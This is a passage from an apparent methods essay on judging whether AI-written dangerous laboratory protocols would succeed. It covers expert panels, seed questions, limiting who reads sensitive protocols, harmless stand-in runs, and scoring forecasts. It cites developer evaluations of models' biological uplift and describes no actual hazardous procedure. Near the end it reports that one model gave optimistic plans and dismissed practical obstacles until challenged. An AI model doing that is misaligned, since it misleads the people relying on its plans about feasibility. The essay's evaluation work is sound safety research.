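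Besides changing the laboratory share, Righetti assumes in this scenario that twice as many of these graduates would try. The 90% range for the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, while replacing 0.45 with 0.64 in a product of several factors raises the result by a factor of only 1.4. An evaluator with a limited budget might learn more from studying the other factors than from refining the panel's weights.

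A panel's answer also can't be used directly in such a model. The fluorescent-protein panel judged one protocol carried out by a trained technician, while Righetti's parameter is the share of a population that would succeed. To convert the panel's answer into that share, the analyst needs the probability that the protocol's design is sound and the share of people who could carry out a sound protocol.

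The calculation must keep these two quantities separate, because a flaw in the design would stop every group that follows the protocol. If success depended entirely on a design with a 45% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one of ten groups succeeds would still be 45%, not the 99.7% that independent attempts would give. Risk models usually simulate thousands of possible outcomes and count how many end badly, so in each simulation the analyst should decide whether the design is sound once for all groups, not separately for each group. It is also worth running the model with both the performance-weighted and the equal-weighted answer to see whether the choice affects the final estimate.

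### Who reads a sensitive protocol

Everyone who reads a dangerous protocol could leak it, and a panel of eleven, two outside reviewers, a facilitator and two analysts add up to sixteen people. The evaluator can reduce the risk by having the experts read the protocol in a secure room, without copies or phones, and by recording who saw which version.

Harmless seed questions allow a bigger reduction in the number of people who read the protocol. The evaluator can recruit widely, score everyone on the seeds, and show the sensitive protocol only to those who did well. On the fluorescent-protein panel, the cloning specialist and the chemist alone would have given 0.42 instead of 0.45, with half as many readers. But the seed results must arrive before the experts answer the target questions, which lengthens the schedule. The panel also loses whatever the low scorers know. Here it would have lost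 the laboratory head, who had two years' experience with a similar script. One solution is to ask low scorers general questions that reveal nothing about the protocol, such as how reliable a particular robot is.

Splitting the protocol among specialists limits what each one learns, but each one then judges only some of the steps, and the panel may miss that the output of one step doesn't suit the next. At least one or two people should read the whole protocol.

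Reviewers outside the secure room must still be able to check the result. The evaluator can publish the seed questions, everyone's seed answers, the scores and the pooled probability, because none of these describes the protocol. The evaluator can share the full target question and the experts' reasons with a few reviewers who have permission to see them.

### When a harmless stand-in beats another panel

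If the first panel leaves the evaluator undecided, a second panel may not help much, because it reads the same text and probably shares the first one's blind spots. If it also gives 0.45, the evaluator can be somewhat more confident in the number but knows hardly any more about the protocol.

A stand-in is a harmless protocol that the same model wrote and that shares the dangerous protocol's difficult features, such as the same small volumes on the same robot. Suppose the stand-in would work 90% of the time if the dangerous protocol works, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If the dangerous protocol's prior probability of working is 0.45, a success with the stand-in raises it to 0.45 × 0.9/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3), or 0.71. A failure lowers it to 0.10.

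Again, whether the run is worth the money depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, a failed stand-in would change the decision from tightening the safeguards to leaving them alone. At 0.09, the evaluator would tighten the safeguards either way and could save the cost of the run.

The stand-in also has to be a close match. If it would work 70% of the time when the dangerous protocol works and 50% of the time when it doesn't, a success moves the probability only to 0.53 and a failure only to 0.33. The experts on the panel are the natural people to judge how close the match is, and they should do so before the run, since anyone who dislikes the result can find differences afterwards.

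A second panel is the better choice when the first had no well-calibrated members, or when the discussion showed that its members had understood the question differently. It is also better when no harmless experiment can imitate the doubtful part of the protocol.

### Scoring the panel afterwards

In week 10 the technician runs the fluorescent-protein protocol. Suppose the culture reaches 38% of the control's brightness, which counts as a failure. The performance-weighted forecast then has a Brier score of 0.20 and the equal-weighted one 0.41. If the culture instead reached 50%, a success, the scores would be 0.31 and 0.13. The result of a single run can determine which method scores better, almost regardless of the methods' quality.

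An evaluator who assesses many protocols can do much better by running a random sample of them. Say a panel has given 200 harmless protocols an average success probability of 0.45, and the laboratory has time to run 20. The evaluator picks the 20 at random after the panel has answered. If the laboratory chose them itself, it would probably choose the most promising, and the panel would look too pessimistic.

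If each of the 20 had a 45% chance of working, independently of the others, about nine should work, and the number would be between five and 13 in 96% of such samples. Fifteen or more would work less than 1% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the panel underestimates the model. Underestimating is the more serious error for an evaluator worried about missing a danger. Each measured result also gives every expert another seed score, so if the same people agree to serve again, the next panel can start with 30 seeds per person instead of ten.

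Experts also have a reason to take care if they know that somebody will check. They should not know which protocols will be drawn, because they might put more effort into those. Dangerous protocols cannot enter the draw, so the evaluator should include harmless ones that are equally long and difficult.

### How evaluators judge feasibility now

Experts already rate AI-written plans before new models come out. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry develop dangerous scenarios with the model, then rate them from 0 to 4 for uplift (how much the model helped) and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. A feasibility score of 3 means a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant modifications, and a 1 means the plan has a plausible structure but significant gaps.

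The specialists found the scenarios largely feasible. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0. If the chemists' judgment had been scored, a reader could tell whether the third was the most careful of them or just an outlier. The specialists had also helped produce the scenarios they rated, which may have made them more generous.

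Anthropic's published account of these human-run evaluations gives no probabilities of success and mentions no seed questions. This is only one company's account, and other developers or government institutes may score their experts. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also summarized the biological findings as a judgment about which thresholds the model had crossed.

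A separate exercise in the Mythos 5.1 evaluation shows what seeds could add. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The same graders rated all five plans and could not reliably tell which came from the two plant-disease specialists. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, conclude that the model largely made up for the other biologists' lack of expertise. Another possible explanation is that the graders could not recognize the better plans. Anthropic could have tested this by first having them grade seeds, in this case harmless plans with known laboratory results.

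Anthropic is more sceptical of its automated tests. It plans to retire a test in which models design pieces of DNA, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a living cell. The same doubt applies to a plan that an expert has graded 3 but nobody has run. The company also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic first plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. A panel should therefore read a protocol without the model's assurances that it will work.

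The next model's evaluation rated the feasibility of plans on a ten-point scale, and no plan has yet scored above 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the company's higher biological threshold, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is not a 30% chance of success, so nobody can use it in a cost calculation.

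An evaluator could keep such a scale and measure how often plans with each grade work. The graders would rate 40 harmless AI-written plans alongside the sensitive ones, and a laboratory would run only the harmless ones. If ten of the harmless plans received the top grade and seven of those worked, the top grade would correspond to a success rate of about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%. If plans with low grades worked just as often, the grades would be of little use for predicting laboratory results.
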